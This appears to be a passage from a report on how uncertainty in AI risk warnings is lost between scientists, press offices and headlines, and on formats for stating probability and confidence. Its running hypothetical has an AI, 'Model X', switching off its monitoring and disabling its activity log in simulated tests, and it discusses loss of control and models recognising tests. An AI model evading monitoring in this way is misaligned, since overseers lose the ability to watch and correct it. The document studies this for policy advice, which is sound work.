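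The press notice describes the same prospect with three different levels of certainty. In its account of Burnham's conversations, it says very cautiously that he thinks "it looks like we could be approaching a moment" when AI development needs hardly any people. It then says that this "would be" a tipping point, which is still conditional. But in the quotation that his office prepared for journalists, Burnham says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Reporters are more likely to copy the quotation than any other part of a press notice, and this one expresses the least doubt of the three versions.

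The notice also describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", but some people did expect it. Amodei, whom Burnham had spoken to two days earlier, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

His office made the warning more alarming, but it also left out two of the letter's more worrying statements. One was that nobody has "reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will work on much more powerful AI. The other, which Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham* for Politics.co.uk, was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

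That second statement is important to anyone deciding whether to wait. SAGE gave ministers similar advice in February 2020, telling them that more modelling was unlikely to change its conclusions soon. Taken together with "highly uncertain", the second statement means that AISI does not know whether AI will outrun control, and that a government that waits to find out may learn too late. The notice omits both of these points and mentions only the tipping point.

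Whether the missing words did harm depends on who was reading. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, a review of the government's cyber defences and an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. These steps are small compared with the harm he described, so he would have had good reason to take them whether the likelihood of that harm was 2% or 50%. The other G20 governments have a harder decision, because he wants them to agree that independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. An official in a doubtful government would want to know how sure the British scientists were, but could not learn that from the notice.

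### From "human intervention" to "human control"

The notice also changed what the warning was about. AISI's primer defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Burnham's prepared quotation describes it as systems that "could build themselves without human control". ITPro then ran the story as *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), a headline about how AI operates rather than how companies build it.

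These are three different events. A driverless train runs without human intervention, but someone in a control room can still stop it. An AI company might likewise automate all its research and still be able to halt it, although AISI's letter gives reasons to worry that it could not. The headline kept the word "could", so someone checking only for hedging would have passed it.

The headline also added "soon", as did Self in the body of his story, where he wrote that AI could soon reach a point where it improves itself. The letter's quoted passages contain no date. The scientists wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but not how far off it was. They also warned that progress could now move extremely quickly, and Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act. "Soon" is a fair guess at what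 Burnham thinks, but a less fair summary of what his scientists had told him.

Other headlines stayed closer to the letter. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) nearly paraphrases the letter's main sentence. The site lists its publication time as 14:58, 16 minutes before the press notice and 26 minutes before the letter, so the headline probably came from Burnham's spoken evidence, unless the reporter had advance copies. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also keeps "could".

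The ABC News headline puts the world "at" a tipping point, which is stronger than the notice's "approaching" but faithful to Burnham, who told the committee that "we're at the tipping point". He also used the phrase to mean the moment when AI could start to do serious harm, whereas in the notice it means the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction.

In Denmark, Jyllands-Posten ran Fischer-Nielsen's report, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026), under a headline that described AISI's staff as the people who know most about AI safety in the world and said their letter was now sending shivers down spines. The line below it warned that the people behind AI could lose control. The headline gives readers a reason to trust the scientists but doesn't tell them how unsure the scientists were.

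Within the stories, direct quotation preserved the caveat best. Self quoted it from the letter, and The Straits Times quoted it from Burnham's evidence. The Associated Press quoted most of the sentence but paraphrased the hedge, writing that AISI believed it "though is not certain". That wording conveys less doubt than "highly uncertain", because it could also describe someone who is 95% sure.

A story credited to Reuters on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), omitted the caveat and presented the judgement as Burnham's own, with the words "Capabilities may advance faster than our ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times version of the Reuters story, published later the same evening, attributed the claim to technical advisers and included their doubts about it.

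The Straits Times printed a three-point summary, labelled as AI-generated, above its story. The first point repeats the warning that AI could advance faster than human control but omits "highly uncertain", which appears in the article below. The second changes AISI's lack of "reliable evidence" to a lack of "reliable proof". This makes the situation sound better than it is, because people often have plenty of evidence for something they can't prove.

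### An attack in the same week

Burnham's evidence included a second uncertain claim: he thought that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline days earlier. This time the press office kept the doubt, writing in the notice that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested it was enabled by AI tools".

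The reporters were less careful. The Straits Times wrote that there was "evidence" that AI had assisted the attack. ABC News and Self both reported that Burnham had said it was "enabled using AI tools", though Self added later in his story that investigations were still under way. Woollacott called it an "AI-fuelled attack". If Burnham did say "enabled" in the committee room, as these stories indicate, he made part of the change himself. The AI-generated summary instead weakened his statement, reporting him as saying only that AI "may already aid cyberattacks".

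Burnham also told MPs about a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to Woollacott, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but The Straits Times wrote that there "were" more attacks. Reports can rise because attacks are more common or because victims are quicker to recognise and report the use of AI. A minister deciding where to spend money on cyber defence would need to know how much each contributed.

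The attack probably made the main warning more persuasive than it should have been. If criminals used AI to break into a government department, that is misuse by people, which is very weak evidence about whether AI systems will escape their developers' control. But the bdnews24 story called the attack "an example of the risks already emerging" after several paragraphs about systems that improve themselves, so a reader could easily conclude that the loss of control had begun.

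### What the letter left out

Even if the press office had kept every word, MPs still could not have told from the warning how likely AISI thought it was to come true. "Could" is not on the British probability yardstick. "Highly uncertain" may mean that the chance is near 50% (a likelihood) or that the evidence is too poor to support any figure (a confidence level).

If a G20 government takes precautions only against risks of at least 10%, an official who reads AISI's "could" as 5% will advise against a precaution. A colleague who reads it as 50%, the most common answer in Wark's survey, will advise in favour. They disagree because "could" is vague enough to allow both readings.

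The letter did contain numbers about what AI can do. Woollacott reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, or more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. These figures are good grounds for concern about cyberattacks, but they measure capabilities and can't be used to calculate the chance that people will lose control.

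AISI had reasons not to give a probability. There is no count of past losses of control to base one on, and "faster than the ability to oversee and control them" is hard to test without a date and a measure of oversight. Even a wide range would still have given Burnham some information. The passages reporters quoted do include two reasons for doubt, the lack of reliable evidence about safety techniques and the risk that signs of acceleration will come late.

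None of those passages mentions anyone who disagreed. Two directors signed the letter, so readers cannot tell whether their scientists were unanimous, just as readers of SAGE's minutes could not. There was plenty of disagreement outside AISI. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), had presented a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in September, and Google DeepMind's October report was only weeks old. AISI itself acknowledged in its primer that there were reasons progress could slow, and that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. Burnham's office published the letter, the notice and the primer on the same afternoon, but the notice doesn't mention a possible slowdown.

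### Other reasons for the firmer tone

The press notice attributes Burnham's view to conversations with AISI and with the leaders of AI companies, so its firmer language may reflect something they told him, not just a poor summary of the letter. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair, on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. He asked both what they were seeing in their own research and how concerned they were about the pace of progress.

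If so, the notice has the same fault as the European Commission's budget speech, because it does not distinguish what the companies told Burnham from what his own scientists told him. Anthropic's shares had been due to start trading nine days before the call.

A press notice also has to announce decisions and give journalists something to quote, and this one had to cover the G20, a cabinet committee, a cyberattack and an amendment to a bill. It did mention AISI's letter, which Burnham's office published ten minutes later. That evening the office also published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), two pages addressed to the MPs. A press officer could reasonably have assumed that anyone who cared about the scientists' doubts would open AISI's letter. Still, the prepared quotation could have included those doubts with six more words, "though our scientists remain highly uncertain."

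One afternoon's documents cannot show how often press offices drop caveats, and eight news outlets are not a representative sample of the coverage. Comparing wording also does not show what readers believed. A reader who saw only "could soon operate without human control" may have discounted it as a typical headline and ended up with a view close to AISI's.

Burnham deserves credit for making the comparison possible. The British public waited almost two years after the Iraq dossier to see how it differed from the secret assessments, and by then the war had happened. AISI's letter was public before most reporters had filed their stories, so Self could quote the caveat missing from the notice. The letter is limited as evidence, however, because de Zoete and Burnikell may have known or guessed that outsiders would read it. AISI's drafts and its conversations with Burnham remain private, so outsiders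 can't tell whether a probability or a scientist's dissent was cut before the letter reached him.

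## Should advisers ever leave uncertainty out on purpose?

Whoever wrote the press notice about Burnham's warning may have left out "highly uncertain" without much thought. Some people think advisers should sometimes drop such words deliberately, because a hedged warning may not move a minister to act. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about the closely related question of whether scientists can report what they know and leave every judgement about what matters to somebody else.

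To compare their answers, suppose testers put Model X through 100 simulated years of work at the tax office. In 30 of those years it switches off its monitoring. In another 14 it turns off part of its activity log, and the testers disagree about whether that counts as switching off monitoring. An adviser counts half of the 14 and gets 37%. On the British yardstick, "unlikely" ends at about 35% and "realistic possibility" starts at about 40%, so neither term fits 37% and he has to pick one.

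### Rudner and Jeffrey

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad a mistake would be:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
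4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in the course of doing science.

A tester should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

If the adviser writes "unlikely", he accepts the hypothesis that the chance is no higher than about 35%. If he is wrong, the tax office may run Model X with too little protection. If he wrongly writes "realistic possibility", the office may pay for protection it doesn't need. On Rudner's view, the adviser has to consider which mistake is worse before choosing between the two terms.

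Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough for a vet to inject a monkey but too low for a doctor to inject a child. If the scientist only declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist applies the doctor's stricter standard to both, the vet will throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

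An adviser who followed Jeffrey would write "about 37%". A minister whose threshold for buying a second monitoring system was 33% would then buy it, and one whose threshold was 42% would not. Either term from the yardstick would mislead one of them if they took it to mean the middle of its range. They would read "unlikely" as 30%, so the first minister would not buy the system, and "realistic possibility" as about 45%, so the second would.

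Rudner had already answered this by arguing that reporting a probability of 37% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 37%, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the problem among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to it, but that they would not save Rudner's view.

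The objection has some force here, because the 37% depends on how the adviser counted the 14 disputed runs. Counting none gives 30%, which is "unlikely", and counting all 14 gives 44%, a "realistic possibility". Elliott argues more generally, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, that scientists make too many choices when collecting, analysing and interpreting data to leave every choice to policymakers.

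### Steele and Betz

The adviser might not be allowed to write 37% even if nobody disputed the figure. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion by examining the form in which scientists must report their results. An adviser who must fit a belief to a coarse official scale has to decide whether to round it up or down, and that decision may change how a reader acts. Steele also distinguished private decisions from public ones. The adviser can privately believe 37% without rounding it, but choosing a word for the briefing affects other people.

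An adviser whose estimate of 37% falls between the ranges for two probability words could follow a rule and use the nearest range. That would give "unlikely", since 37% is two points above that range and three below the next. He would not have to think about consequences, but whoever adopted the rule would have decided that overstating a risk is exactly as bad as understating it by the same amount. A minister worried about severe harm might disagree, though she could see the rule and ask for a different one. Most of the problem disappears if the adviser may print the figure beside the word.

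The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their statements until they are practically beyond doubt. They can spell out an assumption, for example, or say only that something is possible. His model was the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which lets those who lack the evidence for a probability give a range or an order of magnitude, or report that scientists understand the process poorly. Elected politicians then decide how much risk to accept, which Betz considered their job in a democracy.

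This works well for the disputed runs. The adviser can write, "Model X switched off its monitoring in 30% of simulated years, or 44% if we also count years in which it partly disabled its log." He doesn't have to decide which mistake would be worse, and the minister learns more than she would from either term.

It works less well as a forecast, because 100 runs is a small sample. With the usual 95% margins, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. To be surer than that, the adviser has to widen the range. Rudner said that how sure he should be must depend on how serious a mistake would be, and quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. The adviser could be almost certain of being right if he wrote only that Model X might switch off its monitoring, but that would be almost useless to the minister. Elliott describes this as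 a trade-off between giving useful information and keeping values out of it, and concludes that deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement.

According to Elliott, most scholars who work on the subject now reject the **value-free ideal**, the principle that social and ethical values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a conclusion. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) also finds that support for the ideal has fallen since 2000. Betz's method still looks best for this adviser because it reduces a large hidden judgement to a smaller visible one about how wide a range should be.

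Rudner's conclusion doesn't justify advisers hiding their doubts either. He wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and warned against making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". An adviser who chooses "realistic possibility" because he thinks the danger is serious should therefore tell the minister that this is his reason.

Some critics object to advisers weighing consequences at all. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, holds that scientists are responsible for considering the possible consequences of their errors. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Myth of Objective Scientists* calls this an invitation to politicise scientific advice further. In one of Douglas's examples, the remedy for air pollution is cheap, so policymakers would probably adopt it anyway. If the remedy were expensive and created winners and losers,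 the adviser would be taking sides. Delaying an AI model would often be expensive and create winners and losers.

Bright (2018), in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, traces a related concern to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted scientists to keep such values out of their reasoning partly to keep the public's trust. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, treats Rudner's argument as one about what scientists owe their listeners, and argues that it does not apply when they address the public. This does not clearly free an adviser to tailor a message to one minister, because he cannot be sure that she will be the only reader. Judgements that the JIC wrote for military planners, for example, appeared in a public dossier about two weeks later.

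### The campaigners' case

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants politicians to hear the risk of human extinction stated plainly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings she and her colleagues held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to research it.

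García Martínez advises starting with what well-known people have said. A campaigner who says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot, and politicians have no particular reason to believe her. García Martínez instead shows them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a politician suspects the companies of hype, she points out that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

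She uses little technical detail because politicians have to explain their position to colleagues and constituents, and will avoid a subject they can't remember well enough to discuss. She also argues for honesty, saying that people who believe humanity could die out help nobody by concealing that belief.

One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign, although people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. This is good evidence that blunt language does not frighten all politicians away, but we can't tell from it whether more careful language would have failed, because no comparison group heard a version with probabilities and dissent. The 2023 statement doesn't include a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it alongside someone who put it at 50%. García Martínez recommends introducing Bengio by name,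 and a 45-minute meeting would leave time to add that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly", according to the report he chairs.

Other people worried about AI go further and argue that hedged language will never produce urgent political action. They also say that sounding too confident damages credibility only with technical specialists, who don't make the decisions, and that anyone who wants the nuances can look them up. Burnham is one counterexample to the first claim. He read "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs and announced new measures the same day. The Iraq dossier is a counterexample to the second, because it damaged the public's trust. And ministers seldom read the longer documents where they could look up the nuances.

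Leaving out the probability can make even a good adviser look unreliable. Suppose he warns a minister about five unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, but doesn't give her the figures. There is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them happens, in which case she would remember five false alarms even though every estimate was right. If he had told her "10%" each time, she would have no reason to think less of him. Van der Bles's experiments suggest that stating the uncertainty would have reduced her trust in him only slightly when he gave the warnings.

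The opposite worry is that people who want to delay regulation will use any admission of uncertainty as an excuse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that postponing decisions for lack of "enough" evidence could leave policymakers unable to act when they need to. It quotes *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, when scientists had to predict damage before anyone could detect it. But the paper also acknowledges that the future of AI is uncertain, and adds that anyone who says otherwise "is probably trying to sell you something". It argues for acting under uncertainty, which doesn't require hiding it. An adviser who fears that a minister will take "highly uncertain" to mean "wait" can explain what harm waiting might cause, as AISI did in its letter to Burnham.

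### The evidence dilemma as a question about thresholds

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting early on measures that may not work and waiting while people are exposed to harm. Nobody can say whether the evidence is strong enough without knowing what the minister would use it for, which is a reason for an adviser not to slant a briefing to avoid the mistake he fears more.

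Each precaution has its own decision threshold, its cost divided by the loss it can be expected to prevent. In this invented case, a serious failure of Model X would cost £10 billion, and experts' estimates of its likelihood run from 1% to 10%:

| Precaution | Cost | Chance it works | Threshold | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | £20 million | 50% | 0.4% | Yes, on every estimate |
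| Human checks on each decision | £400 million | 80% | 5% | Depends on the estimate |
| Taking the model out of use | £3 billion | 100% | 30% | No, on every estimate |

Although the experts disagree by a factor of ten, the minister can consider each precaution separately, and can order the extra monitoring now and refuse to withdraw the model. Only the decision about human checks depends on who is right, so better evidence would be useful there. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* similarly recommends that regulation start with rules on process, which help governments identify and study risks before they have settled on the right substantive rules.

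The adviser can put the remaining choice to her by asking, "How likely would this failure have to be before you paid for human checks?" If she answers 5%, he can tell her that some experts' estimates are higher and others are lower. She then knows that she is choosing between the risk of wasting £400 million and the risk of a much larger loss, and the adviser has not made that choice for her by adjusting his wording.

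A minister may not want to name a figure, especially in writing, and there is no agreed price for human extinction. She could instead ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule statisticians call **minimax**. In the example, she would have to withdraw Model X however small the risk, because withdrawing it would lose at most £3 billion and keeping it could lose £10 billion or more. Jeffrey thought that people who followed this rule were in effect assuming the worst of all possible worlds. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said there was no account of when to use it.

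### Detail, emphasis and exaggeration

The case for simple messages is strongest when the omitted detail could not change the minister's decision. If her threshold for acting is 5%, she will remember the rest of the briefing better without the dispute about the 14 runs. The dispute should stay in if her threshold is 40%, because it could then change her decision.

Choosing what to emphasise is harder to judge. "Model X has more than a one-in-three chance of switching off its monitoring" and "Model X will probably leave its monitoring on" are both accurate if the probability of a switch-off is 37%. Rudner's argument supports leading with the first statement if a missed danger would be much worse than a wasted precaution. Campaigners have an extra reason to stress the danger, because several of the politicians García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.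 A civil servant can't rely on someone else to give the other side, since the minister may not get a second briefing. Whoever gives the briefing should include the 37% figure, so that the listener can correct for the emphasis.

An adviser who writes "likely" for 37% because the minister would otherwise refuse to act is exaggerating, and none of these arguments supports that. Rudner wrote about how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim, and he wanted the value judgements involved to be explicit. The argument against delay is that governments should sometimes act on a low probability, in which case the adviser does not need to inflate it.

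An adviser who has five minutes to persuade a minister, and is sure she underestimates how bad the harm would be, should spend the time explaining the harm. Exaggerating its probability is easiest to sympathize with in this case, but she may then use the false figure in other decisions. If she discovers that her advisers have been doubling their estimates, she will start halving them, including those from advisers who told her the truth.

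## Which formats keep probability and confidence intact?

An adviser who has decided to report 37% still has to choose a format. Officials will shorten his paper and a press office may quote it, so he needs a format that others can copy without changing the meaning. The options range from two numbers in brackets to a structured argument with many parts, and the evidence is much stronger for the numbers in brackets than for any other option.

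### Words with numbers in brackets

Putting the range beside the word, as in "Model X is unlikely (25% to 35%) to switch off its monitoring", adds three words, and the reader doesn't have to look up "unlikely" in the official table.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this format on the IPCC's terms in an experiment published in 2009. Volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others had the range printed in the sentence. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), summarises this line of research. Readers' estimates often disagreed with the IPCC's table, and giving them the table helped only slightly. They took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant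 and low ones to be higher. Some also ranked the terms in a different order from the IPCC's.

Readers understood the IPCC's probability terms better when the sentence included the numerical range. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in a 2014 study. Readers again took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the numbers appeared beside the words, readers' answers moved closer to the official ranges and they distinguished the terms better. The pattern was similar across countries.

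Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numbers appear right beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the official US intelligence terms on 924 people online. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, a second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth got no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially. With them, 66% of readings matched the official meaning, compared with 32% for the group without numbers. A table of probability terms in an annex may therefore do very little for a busy minister. Even with the range in the same sentence, about a third of readings were still wrong.

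Better tables of probability terms might also help. In 2015, Emily Ho, Budescu and colleagues built new ones based on how people, including intelligence analysts, already understood the terms. Readers understood these tables better than the official American and British ones, but a table can't help readers whose copy of the briefing no longer includes it.

Copying the percentage range along with a term also preserves the term's meaning when an assessment passes between governments, as AI risk assessments often do. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out several official scales. On NATO's scale, "likely" means 60% to 90% and "highly likely" means anything above that. An event with an 85% chance is "likely" in a NATO paper but "highly likely" in a British one.

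The same person may interpret a probability term differently from one use to the next. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, some studies found that people's interpretations depend on context, including how common they think the event is. "Unlikely" might therefore suggest a smaller chance when it describes an AI catastrophe than when it describes a late train.

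The format's main weakness is that an official range can be too wide for the decision. The minister with a 2% threshold still cannot tell from "remote chance (up to 5%)" whether to buy her precaution. Analysts who can be more precise should print their own range, such as "remote chance (1% to 3%)".

A range can also give readers the wrong idea of how likely each value in it is. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns that people may think every value is equally likely, or that the middle is most likely if the range comes with a best estimate. Analysts who believed the true figure was either 0.5% or 7.5% would mislead the minister by writing "0.5% to 7.5%", because that range includes values they have ruled out. They need to give both figures and say what determines which is right.

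### A confidence rating with its reasons

A bracket gives the likelihood but does not show how good the evidence is. British intelligence analysts report that separately, in what the UK government calls an Analytical Confidence Rating. They choose high, moderate or low with a standard evaluation tool that has three headings. Each can point to a different remedy when the subject is AI:

| Heading | What analysts examine | A sensible response to weakness here |
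|---|---|---|
| Information base | The information and sources behind the assessment | Ask the developer for more access |
| Analytical rigour | How they examined that information | Ask a second team to check the reasoning |
| Complexity and volatility | How the subject affects the assessment, including how fast it is changing | Set an early date for a new assessment |

The confidence rating combines all three headings into one word. If an assessment of Model X has "low confidence" because its developer withheld the training records, the minister can demand them. If confidence is low because a new version comes out every month, the records won't help much. She can tell these cases apart only from the short statement that accompanies the rating, so an official who cuts the statement and keeps "low confidence" removes the more useful of the two.

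Readers may also confuse confidence with likelihood. Suppose analysts rate an event "highly unlikely (10% to 20%)" with "low confidence". They don't mean the confidence rating to shift the range, but one minister might conclude that the chance is below 10%, and another might move it towards 50%. Many of the IPCC's own authors moved their estimates towards 50% when Kause and colleagues showed them likelihood terms with "medium confidence". That survey used bare labels, whereas British ratings come with reasons, so it is only indirect evidence about how British ratings are read. The UK government says that academic research informed its choice of probability terms, but its guidance cites none for the confidence ratings.

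Analysts could avoid much of the confusion by describing how far the estimate might move. "A month of testing could change this figure to anything between 2% and 30%" is hard to mistake for a likelihood. It also helps the minister decide whether to pay for the testing. This works only if the analysts can say what the tests might find, and for some alignment questions they can't.

### Belief and plausibility

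*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes putting numbers on ignorance. It uses a branch of mathematics called evidence theory, in which **belief** is the strength of the evidence for a claim and **plausibility** is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

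For AI risk, an expert would divide a total of 1 between evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third:

| Case | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| No evidence either way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
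| The die shows a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% |
| Almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Many people would say "50%" in both of the first two cases, but belief and plausibility keep them apart.

When a minister has to decide, belief and plausibility can lead to opposite choices. The precaution described earlier costs £1 billion and averts a £50 billion loss. If her experts have almost no evidence, as in the last row, using the belief of 0.1% gives an expected loss of £50 million, so she should refuse the precaution. Using the plausibility of 99.7% gives an expected loss of nearly £50 billion, so she should buy it. She therefore still needs either a probability or a rule for choosing between the two numbers. Always using plausibility would be much like minimax, since almost any precaution looks worthwhile against a danger that nobody can rule out.

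Lohn's formula for getting back to a probability divides the evidence for an outcome by all the evidence, for and against. The die gives 1/6 ÷ 3/6, or 1/3. The last row gives 0.001 ÷ 0.004, or 25%. Swapping the two amounts of evidence in that row would raise the answer to 75%, even though the experts would still be 99.6% ignorant. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead give about 50% in both cases. With no evidence, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

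Combining several experts is harder still. Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%, and they have worked independently. The result depends on what each of them means by the rest:

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Treatment of conflict | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None arises | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Counts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
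| Evidence against catastrophe | Discarded (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In the first case, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so each expert's evidence for it reinforces the other's. The remaining ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a belief in catastrophe of 0.32. In the other two cases, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and against it with a weight of 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the conflict between them, which Yager's rule moves to ignorance. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%.

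Opinions of 15% and 20% can combine to 4.2% because the method in effect starts from 50% and treats each expert's lower figure as independent evidence that the risk is lower. If both experts had instead started from 1%, and separate discoveries had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, standard probability theory would combine them to about 81%. An adviser who doesn't know where the experts started should not combine their answers this way.

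It is also doubtful that experts on alignment risk are independent, because many of them read the same few company reports. Lohn recommends a different method, closer to averaging, for experts who interpret the same evidence. In one of his examples, that method combines two experts' beliefs of 4.5% and 6% into 5.2%, while treating the experts as independent gives 7.8%.

Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He adds that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and may estimate them less accurately. He had not yet seen anyone apply the method to AI risk. A headline writer could also easily report a plausibility of 99.7% as near-certain doom.

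Policymakers can follow his practical advice without the mathematics. He wants them to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. An expert who answers "25%, but there is hardly any evidence either way" tells the minister most of what she would learn from the table, in words she can repeat.

### Safety cases

A developer writes a **safety case** to show, step by step, why its system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim is broken into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. Every assumption is listed separately, so a reader can see which conclusion depends on it.

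In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an argument that releasing an AI system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk because the system lacked the ability to cause serious harm. They took a seven-part fragment of the argument and calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part to be 95% sure of the whole fragment.

All seven parts have to hold. If doubts about them are independent, confidence in the whole is the confidence in each part multiplied by itself seven times. The developer therefore needs a number whose seventh power is 0.95, which is about 0.993, or 99.3%. Lower confidence in the parts quickly weakens the whole:

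| Confidence in each of seven parts | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |

An argument with 50 such parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expected even 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for parts that involve a judgement about the future.

They also added up the doubts and got nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. Addition does not assume that the parts are independent. The chance that at least one part is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so addition gives a minimum for the developer's confidence. If the same flaw would break all seven parts at once, for instance because every part relied on a test the model had recognised, seven parts at 95% would still give 95% for the whole. In that case, assuming independence makes the developer look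 less certain than it may be.

The opposite is true when one argument backs up another. Suppose a claim holds if either of two arguments is sound, and the developer is 80% sure of each. If the arguments are independent, there is a 4% chance that both fail, so the developer can be 96% sure of the claim. If any flaw in one would also defeat the other, confidence stays at 80%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help developers reach high confidence, but a developer who overestimates how diverse the arguments are will be too confident.

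Anthropic's August risk report makes eight main claims, including one that hidden misalignment is very unlikely and others that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. Readers can't simply multiply the probabilities of the eight claims together, because some claims matter only if others are false. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic has set out this argument more formally than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons.

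The numbers in a safety case are easy to misread. If a developer is 95% confident in the argument that Model X is safe, that does not mean there is a 5% chance of disaster, since a system can be safe even though the argument for its safety is wrong. The main claim may also contain a probability of its own. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the risk of disaster is 1%, and that the risk would be 20% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then

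0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

More than half of the total risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An official who cuts "95% confident" and leaves "the risk is 1%" roughly halves the risk stated in the briefing.

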